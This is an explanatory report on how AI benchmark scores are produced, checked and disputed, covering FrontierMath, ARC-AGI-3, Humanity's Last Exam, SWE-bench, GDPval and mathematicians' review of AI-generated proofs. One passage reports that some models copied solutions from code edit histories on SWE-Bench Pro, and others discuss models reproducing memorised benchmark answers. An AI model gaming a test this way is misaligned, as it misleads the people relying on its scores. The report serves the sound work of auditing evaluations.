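OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and said the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath's problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The problems take specialists hours or days. Epoch AI kept them unpublished so that no model could train on them, and the public could not yet use o3.

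OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this publicly only on the day of the announcement, in a one-line acknowledgement added to its preprint. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor objected in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had required the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign confidentiality agreements and keep their work out of online editors, but many of them did not know that an AI company would see the answers.

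Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and explained that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but commenters pointed out that a lab that can run a test as often as it likes can still use it to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, personally thought the 25% score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run an independent test.

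Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor.

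A holdout set lets a checker compare a model's score on problems the lab has seen with its score on problems whose answers the lab lacks. With only 50 problems in the holdout set, the comparison can reveal only large differences. If o3 had solved 25% of the other 250 problems, its holdout score would have had to be about 13 points lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model scored about 10%. Chance can't explain a drop from 25% to 10%, since the standard errors on the two problem sets were only about three and two points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more powerful software around the model, given it more computing time, or tested it on a different set of problems. An earlier edition had 180 problems, and the one Epoch AI used had 290.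 OpenAI's December chart had shown two figures for o3, a lower one of 10% or less and the higher one reported in headlines.

Later evidence supports the explanation based on computing time. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, had tested the December preview and compared it with the released model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says that, according to OpenAI, the product did not offer the preview's level of computing and was also tuned for chat. OpenAI had therefore published a score for one system and then sold a different one under the same name. The 25% could have been accurate for the preview, but no customer could have reproduced it. Epoch AI's re-run also can't show whether access to the problems helped OpenAI, because the model, the computing time and the problem set may all have changed at once.

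Epoch AI has since promised to tell every contributor about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish its sponsorship and access agreements without being asked. It now states on its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. For the tests it runs itself, it also publishes the code that defines the task, an error bar of one standard error, and a log of every question and answer. The FrontierMath logs cover only the public problems, so readers still have to trust Epoch AI's results on the rest.

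An outsider can reproduce a score exactly and still get a wrong result if the answer key contains mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The new version corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and removes 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed much the same. Both of o3's figures come from the flawed version, so they probably understate how well it did, though they still show the gap between preview and product. Current models score much higher. Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected main set in June 2026.

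### When the outside score is too low

It can be a mistake to treat the outsider's figure as the true one, as the o3 case encouraged people to do. A test run by ARC Prize in 2026 shows why. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar two-dimensional games with no instructions and scores it on how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics.

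In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders trace much of the problem to the harness, the software that sends the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The official harness deleted the private reasoning of the model, Sol, after every action. Sol could still see a list of its past moves and brief notes on them, but without its earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

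OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The official 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so the fair comparison for the 38.3% is the 13.3%. The 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also comes from a different set, so Sol's 38.3% did not clearly beat it, although The Decoder compared the two models in its headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

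OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, agreed that general settings open to every customer are fair. He ruled out only software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He accepted that different providers would use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

ARC Prize followed this approach when it tested GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Effort made little difference with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. Astra then scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off. An outsider who ran the standard harness at low effort could have accurately reported a score of 17.5% on a test that Astra can almost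 complete.

Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize still wants the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage without special help. Someone choosing a model to work with will care more about the other score. The 7.8% for Sol misled only readers who took it as the limit of what the model could do. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, labelled, on its leaderboard.

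### Scores that nobody compares

All of these disputes began because two parties had run the same test, but often only one party has. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model release. The most common, a 2025 mathematics competition called AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16.0%.

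Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since a company selling a coding tool will choose coding tests. But developers also wrote or co-wrote 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. Even when companies use the same benchmark, their results can be hard to compare if they present it differently. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

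Baack and colleagues read press releases and company blogs but not system cards or technical reports, where labs often publish more scores. Their figures therefore measure what companies chose to advertise, and probably understate how many scores rivals have in common. They also cover only one year. Still, the pattern fits the database that Reuel and colleagues described, where scores from more than one party were rare.

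Independent testers check some benchmarks more than others. Epoch AI began with benchmarks that were convenient to run and already widely used, and GPQA Diamond was the second most popular in the collection that Baack and colleagues assembled. Epoch AI's reassuring comparison of eight developers therefore comes from the area where checking is most common. A developer's private test gets much less scrutiny. In the first day after Astra's launch, OpenAI's figure for how often the model makes things up, measured on an internal benchmark, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate a standard error, let alone re-run the test to see which figure was right.

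## Releasing evaluation data or keeping it private

Everyone who writes a benchmark has to choose whether to publish its questions and answers. If OpenAI published those from its internal test of how often Astra makes things up, outsiders could check the 4.2% figure, but later models could also learn the answers, and a high score would then mean little.

### What outsiders can do with the data

Evaluation data consists of the questions, the answer key, the grading rules and the models' outputs. An outsider who has all of it, rather than only the published score, can look for wrong answers in the key and for tasks so vague that a good solution fails. They can also regrade the outputs or test models that the lab left out.

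Re-grading is worth doing because graders differ. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks that test how well AI agents use outside software such as search engines and databases. Three AI models graded every answer. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader and 62.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the grader, with fifth place when the grader was another Claude model. Half of the tasks are public, so anyone can repeat the grading on them with a fourth model.

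### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions with short answers that a program can mark. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, organised it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues described it in the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in 2026.

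Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, the models failed to answer about 13,000, which went on to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

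This procedure tends to collect mistakes, so a small error rate among submissions can become a large one in the finished test. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the difficulty check. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed, making up about 16% of the 13,000 that did.

The organisers knew errors would get through. Before release, they had students from leading US universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions, and used the first sample to find and remove troublesome types of question. They estimated that experts would disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval for this estimate is roughly 10% to 20%. After release, they ran a public review with rewards for reporting errors and checked each report by hand. They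 also looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

FutureHouse, an outside non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, found a higher error rate in 2025 when it checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human reviewers and AI tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with the published literature. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

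The organisers replied in the *Nature* version. They had several experts re-review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated the disagreement rate at about 18%. If a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the rate rose to 25%, close to the outside figure. They argued that one reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search wouldn't find. But an answer that only its author can confirm makes a poor benchmark question even if it is right, since nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong.

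The largest recheck came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, several models that attempted each question eight times, and a final internal review. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the worked explanation, which has no effect on scores. Many of the uncertain questions come from fields such as engineering and the humanities where the team could not settle the answer, so these counts do not mean that three quarters of HLE is wrong.

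Their test results give a better idea of how much the errors mattered. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original text questions and 43.3% on the corrected ones. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. For that 38-point gain to raise the overall score by 10 points, the changed questions must make up about 26% of the test, and most other models' results imply a similar share. Some changes fixed only notation, so 26% is an upper estimate of the share of questions with wrong or misleading answers.

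Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when they revised the answer key, which could have biased it towards answers that models tend to give. The ranking of the models barely changed, though, as happened when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. The flawed version of HLE would therefore have been adequate for choosing between two models, but anyone using it to judge how far models were from expert level would have been off by about ten points.

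Anyone can continue this work because the questions are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page shows how 19 models did on each of 1,792 questions, although 61% of the model-question pairs have no result yet. A question that every strong model gets wrong in the same way is a good one to check for errors.

### What release costs

The most familiar drawback of releasing evaluation data is contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident because developers train on huge collections of web pages. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

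A lab that can see the questions can also tune a model to the test without training on them, for instance by adjusting the prompt or tools until the score rises. OpenAI did something close to this with GDPval, its test of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 was losing marks for formatting errors such as black squares in PDF files. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to check its layouts, and its win rate against human professionals rose by five percentage points. The paper describes the prompt as general and not fitted to particular questions, which is plausible, since checking the layout is good advice for any document. But the gain is likely to be larger on the tasks that inspired the change than on new ones.

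Releasing evaluation data risks misuse only for some subjects. HLE's organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction. This made the rest safe to publish, but it also means that HLE can't measure the knowledge that worries governments most. Labs keep tests of that knowledge private or show them to a few reviewers in confidence.

Privacy also limits what a test can contain. Patwardhan and colleagues removed details that could identify the professionals who wrote the published GDPval tasks, and left out work that needs personal data. Scale AI bought code from start-ups for its SWE-Bench Pro programming test and cannot legally publish that code.

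Finally, replacing a spoiled test takes a lot of expert work, and the new test may still be flawed. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average to complete, and each of the 1,320 tasks went through about five human reviews. To make SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, but it later found that many of the problems they had approved were faulty.

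### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI published the Verified version in August 2024, and it became the standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on it.

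OpenAI's first reason was the quality of the tasks. Its staff audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most commonly, the tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a solution that did the same job under another name failed. In other problems, the tests covered extra features. For example, the original fix to one mathematical function dealt with three bugs, and the tests checked for all three, but the problem described only one.

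The auditors had picked problems that o3 found hard, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole set. Still, the 82 flawed problems they found (59.4% of 138) make up 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for honest improvement.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff thought almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, which could only have come from later material.

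OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the problems. It gave GPT-5 the answer to each problem and 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model rated how much of the problem came back, and for the worst cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem from its ID number alone.

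This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but weaker evidence of how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI did not publish the number of contaminated problems or estimate what each model would have scored without the exposure, and a model may remember a fix that it could have written anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the contamination came from releasing the benchmark. The fixes were public on GitHub before anyone built a test from them, and developers train models on that code. Keeping the list of 500 problems secret would have stopped models from learning the benchmark's own wording, but not the fixes. For test makers, where questions come from therefore matters as much as whether to publish them. OpenAI reached a similar view and called for benchmarks that experts write in private.

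OpenAI recommended that developers use the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in the meantime, since it had found less contamination there and no model could recite a complete fix. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, while AI agents and a researcher counted 200.

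The LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole public set that found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable, and says the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a message. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. All of these checks depended on the tasks being public. SWE-Bench Pro also has 1,134 private tasks, and outsiders cannot check whether 30% of those are broken as well.

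### Ways to release part of the data

Releasing all the evaluation data gives outsiders the most to work with, but the questions can quickly stop being a useful test. To allow for this, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) marks models released after its questions, since their developers could have seen the test. Readers can discount those models' scores, but they can't know by how much.

Many benchmarks now combine a public sample with a private test set. Outsiders can use the sample to see what the tasks are like and check the grading, and a model that has memorised the sample should do worse on the private part. Bandi and colleagues published 500 of their tasks with answers and kept the other 500 private. HLE has a private set too. However, only the owner can see errors in the private part. Outsiders could not have found the mistakes in 42% of FrontierMath's problems by reading them, because most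 of the problems were secret.

A test maker can also publish the questions and encrypt the answers until a set date, as the mathematicians who ran the First Proof test did. No model can learn the answers in the meantime, and the maker can't quietly change them once results come in. But nobody else can check the answers until they are decrypted, and after that date the questions are as exposed as any others. OpenAI recommends putting a password on the files, which keeps out the programs that collect web pages for training data but doesn't stop someone with the password from posting the questions elsewhere.

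A canary string is a long random code that the test maker puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. This method takes almost no effort and leaves the data open to everyone, but it depends on developers to do the filtering and on everyone who copies a question to include the code. The filter would miss a paraphrase on a forum or a solution in a blog post. For SWE-bench, it would also have missed the original GitHub pages, which had no canary strings.

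Fresh questions avoid some of these problems, because a model can't have trained on a bug report written after its training ended. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps adding recent software problems. The best result on it was 19.25%, while an agent with identical settings reached 43.20% on the original SWE-bench. HLE's organisers also plan a rolling edition, with new questions and corrections, for researchers to move to once models score about as high as the errors in the original allow. However, when a test is refreshed, scores from different months come from different questions, so a model that scores 40% in March and another that scores 45% in September may be equally good. Someone also has to pay for new questions indefinitely.

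The last design is to have a trusted party hold the questions and run the test. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists one such test, AA-Briefcase, which the firm wrote and keeps private. It asks agents to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos for realistic business tasks. Readers have to trust the firm's questions, grading and independence, and the dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows how quickly they can lose that trust. The questions could also still leak, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs only there. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) analysed the models' mistakes only on the public tasks, to avoid leaking the private ones.

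### GDPval and its 220 public tasks

GDPval has at least 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. The tasks come from professionals' real work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Patwardhan and colleagues published the instructions and supporting files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and kept about 1,100 others private.

GDPval's main results come from 220 public tasks. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as the expert's or better. An outsider can run a model on the same tasks but also needs professional graders to reproduce the score. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and OpenAI's design called for nine comparisons per task for each model. Grading one model therefore takes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year of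 full-time work for one person if they are done one at a time.

OpenAI also offered an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two human experts. If there were no ties, a grader choosing at random would agree with an expert about half the time, so the automated grader's advantage over chance was roughly three quarters of the humans'. OpenAI advises against using the automated grader as a full substitute for human experts.

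Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, has run the public GDPval tasks on many companies' models, giving each one the same tools and web access, according to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page. A panel of judges compares pairs of outputs, and the firm turns the results into ratings like those of chess players, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600 points, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The ratings show which model does better work, but not whether either model matches a professional, which was the point of the original test.

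Researchers have used different subsets of GDPval and scored them differently. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes having Gemini 3 Pro mark the work from 1 to 5, without the human experts' versions for comparison. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) uses OpenAI's written marking criteria and reports scores on 201 tasks, leaving out 19 that involve audio, video or other media. *Verify by Doing* (2026) uses the same criteria on 133 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, and warns that its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's win rates. All three call their test GDPval, so the name alone, as with MATH, does not identify the tasks or scoring method used.

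At least one group has trained an AI system on the public GDPval tasks. *ARCANE* (2025) used 175 of the 220 tasks for training and 44 others for testing, which was legitimate because it kept the two sets apart and reported the split. But readers could learn very little from such a system's score on all 220 tasks, because it has already trained on most of them.

### Measuring the gap between public and private scores

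*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a formula for estimating how much public exposure has raised a model's score:

inflation gap = score on the public set − score on a matched private set

The private tasks must match the public ones in difficulty, or the gap will reflect difficulty as well as exposure. The table compares three attempts to measure the gap.

| Comparison | Public or older tasks | Private or newer tasks | Gap in points | How alike the tasks are |
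|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 | Open-source code against start-ups' private code |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 | The same |
| SWE-bench against its live version, best results | 43.2% | 19.3% | 23.9 | Same kind of task, but newer and from more projects |
| MCP-Atlas, 20 models | Varies | Varies | −0.8 to +9.6 | Random halves of one set |

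The largest gaps come from the least similar tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop on SWE-Bench Pro to the difficulty of commercial code. The public set was new when they ran the models, so developers had little time to train on it. The live version of SWE-bench offers a partial check on difficulty. Agents solved 22.96% of its new problems from the original 12 projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were smaller. This difference is consistent with developers having tuned their agents to the original projects, but at four points it is too small to explain the drop from 43% to 19%.

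MCP-Atlas gives the cleanest comparison because Bandi and colleagues split the tasks at random. The standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points for a typical model, so a gap of 9.6 points is too large to be luck for a single model. But all 20 models took the same two halves, so if the public half was slightly easier, all of them would have gained. Only Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored higher on the private half. An easier public half is a weaker explanation for the differences between companies. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and the open models 3.8. Bandi and colleagues treat these figures as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination, partly because they tested only a few models from each company.

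*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a comparison of 20 models on public questions and closely matched private versions. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The matching had passed formal checks, but a remaining difference in difficulty could still explain part of the gap.

### How large a private set needs to be

Suppose a model scores 60% on 500 public tasks and 50% on 100 private ones. The gap is ten points, which looks like a clear sign of contamination. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both scores:

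SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = √(0.00048 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.055

The standard error of the gap is 5.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model that had never seen the public tasks would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

The private set accounts for 84% of the squared error, so adding public tasks hardly helps. With unlimited public tasks, the standard error would still be 5 points. Adding private tasks helps much more, as the table shows for the same two scores.

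| Private tasks | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4 points | −5 to 25 |
| 100 | 5.5 points | −1 to 21 |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 2 to 18 |
| 300 | 3.6 points | 3 to 17 |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 4 to 16 |

With about 120 private tasks, an observed ten-point gap would be just significant. But a test of that size would miss a true ten-point gap about half the time, because chance would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 300 private tasks. Detecting a true gap of five points, from 60% to 55%, requires about 1,500 tasks in each set. At GDPval's seven hours per task, a professional would need 2,100 hours to complete even 300 tasks once, not counting the time to review the tasks or grade a model's work.

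If the private tasks are harder than the public ones, adding more of them measures the gap in scores more precisely but doesn't show what caused it. The best protection is to write all the tasks first and then choose the private ones at random, so that any difference in difficulty is due to chance, which the standard error already accounts for. If that is no longer possible, a tester can run a model whose training finished before the public tasks came out. If that model also scores ten points lower on the private tasks, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both sets while a newer model drops ten points, contamination or tuning becomes the more likely explanation.

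Scale AI's held-out set for SWE-Bench Pro has 858 problems that resemble the 731 public ones but come from different projects. With sets of that size, a gap of about five points between a model's scores on the two would be statistically significant. Deng and colleagues published no scores on the held-out set with the benchmark because they were saving it to check later models for overfitting.

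## Mathematicians reading AI-generated proofs

A mathematician can check a proof from its text alone. A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from a definition, an earlier step or a proven theorem. A reader who accepts every step has to accept the conclusion, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to review an AI lab's results independently, and a reader who finds a gap in a proof can point to the line. But it is hard to find people who can read the argument, and labs and mathematicians have tried several ways of organising reviewers.

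### What a reader checks

A careful reader starts with the statement of the theorem, because a correct proof of a weak theorem doesn't support a strong announcement. The reader compares its definitions and conditions with the ones specialists normally use. The reader then looks up each published theorem the proof relies on, confirms that its conditions hold, and redoes the calculations. It also helps to check whether the same reasoning would prove something known to be false, because then at least one step must be wrong.

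Readers look hardest at the point where earlier attempts failed and want to know what the new proof does differently there.

### The unit distance proof

OpenAI showed its disproof of the unit distance conjecture to outside mathematicians before announcing it. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This grows only slightly faster than *n*, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*.

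Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, explain the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to improve on it is to pick a richer number system, called a number field, and take larger and larger sets of points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so mathematicians had little reason to go further. The model instead kept the region it took points from at a fixed size and let the degree of the field, a measure of its complexity, grow without limit.

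A reader can check the central count by hand. The construction gives at most (9R²/s²)^f points, and twice the number of pairs is at least (uπR²/4vs²)^f. Here *f* is half the degree of the field, *R* is the radius of the region, *s* is the minimum spacing of the points, *u* measures how many steps of length one the field contains, and *v* measures how thinly its points are spread. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of points by a fixed power if the second bracket is larger than the first. The R² and s² cancel, so the condition is u > 36v/π.

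The proof then needs infinitely many fields in which *v* stays the same while *f* grows. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 guarantees that they exist if r ≤ d²/4, where *d* and *r* are the numbers of generators and relations of a group attached to the fields. A reader can rely on the theorem and check only that this condition holds. In Alon and colleagues' example, *d* is 5 and *r* is at most 6, just below the limit of 25/4.

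Sellke and Sawhney, who were both at OpenAI by then, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew this part of number theory. He writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, heard about the result from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on a video call and at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He learned of his mistake the next morning from an email to him and the other authors. The mathematicians discuss an edited version of the model's output. The model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

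The nine signatories did not all check the proof in full. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, while Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who have that background, had never heard of the problem. The mix of expertise was still useful because Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom knew the problem's history and could judge how significant a solution was. Bloom, who had publicly corrected OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems the year before, called the original proof "completely valid" and credited people with improving it significantly.

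Much of that improvement came from shortening the proof. The model had used many prime numbers at once and had to balance how many it used against the size of the fields, a balance the nine call "unnecessarily subtle". After reading the proof, Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime would work instead. The complete proof now takes a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the shorter length made the checking go smoothly, and that participants might have been less willing to go through a longer version.

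The model proved that a suitable δ exists without giving its value. The companion paper's version of the proof gives a δ of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In separate work, Sawin refined the construction to reach δ = 0.014, which raises the exponent to about 1.014. The best upper bound on the exponent, from 1984, is 4/3.

The reviewers saw a successful proof but no failed attempts. Wood points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. In its announcement, OpenAI describes running the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but doesn't give the size of the collection or the outcome of the other attempts. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing, which shows how reliably they can repeat this success but not how many other problems they failed to solve.

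### First Proof

A test with a fixed list of problems makes failures visible. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians from Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere released First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved but not published. They kept their solutions encrypted for a short time. Anthropic (2026) called First Proof the kind of test the field needs, but warned that the details of how a lab solved the problems matter a lot.

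OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. It claimed six out of ten, according to Anthropic's round-up of that month's research. On 20 February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the attempts, those on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Experts were still reviewing several of the other attempts.

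One withdrawal out of six is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a lab can read a plausible but wrong proof without noticing the error, and that outsiders can find the error within a week when the problem, the attempt and the official solution are all public. The official solution helps most when a model reaches the wrong answer. If the model reaches the right answer by a different route, someone still has to read the whole argument.

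The figure of five out of ten reflects the work of a model that OpenAI was still training that week, with help from its staff. The model solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as training went on, solving problem 4 two days after problem 6. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after hearing from experts, passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like" and wanted to discuss a more rigorous experiment with the organisers.

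An appendix to the submissions contains prompts that aim to simulate these exchanges, not a transcript of them. An outsider can judge each of the ten proofs but must therefore rely on OpenAI's account of how much help the model had. To measure what the model can do by itself, the organisers would have to specify its version, the number of attempts and the permitted help before anyone saw the problems.

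### The Yang–Mills committee

In the unit distance case, OpenAI kept the claim and the proof private until reviewers had finished, then published them on the same day. But for its Yang–Mills result, it announced the claim on 26 October 2026 while five physicists kept the proof.

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove rigorously that a quantum version of the theory exists and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's 1,147-page proof addresses only existence. David Gross chaired the committee, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

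OpenAI supplied its proof both as a manuscript and in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. On 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their work as checking that the definitions and statements in the code were the standard ones and that the code matched the written argument. A week later, without having tried to follow the whole manuscript, they declared themselves satisfied and released the code, about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not release the manuscript and wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

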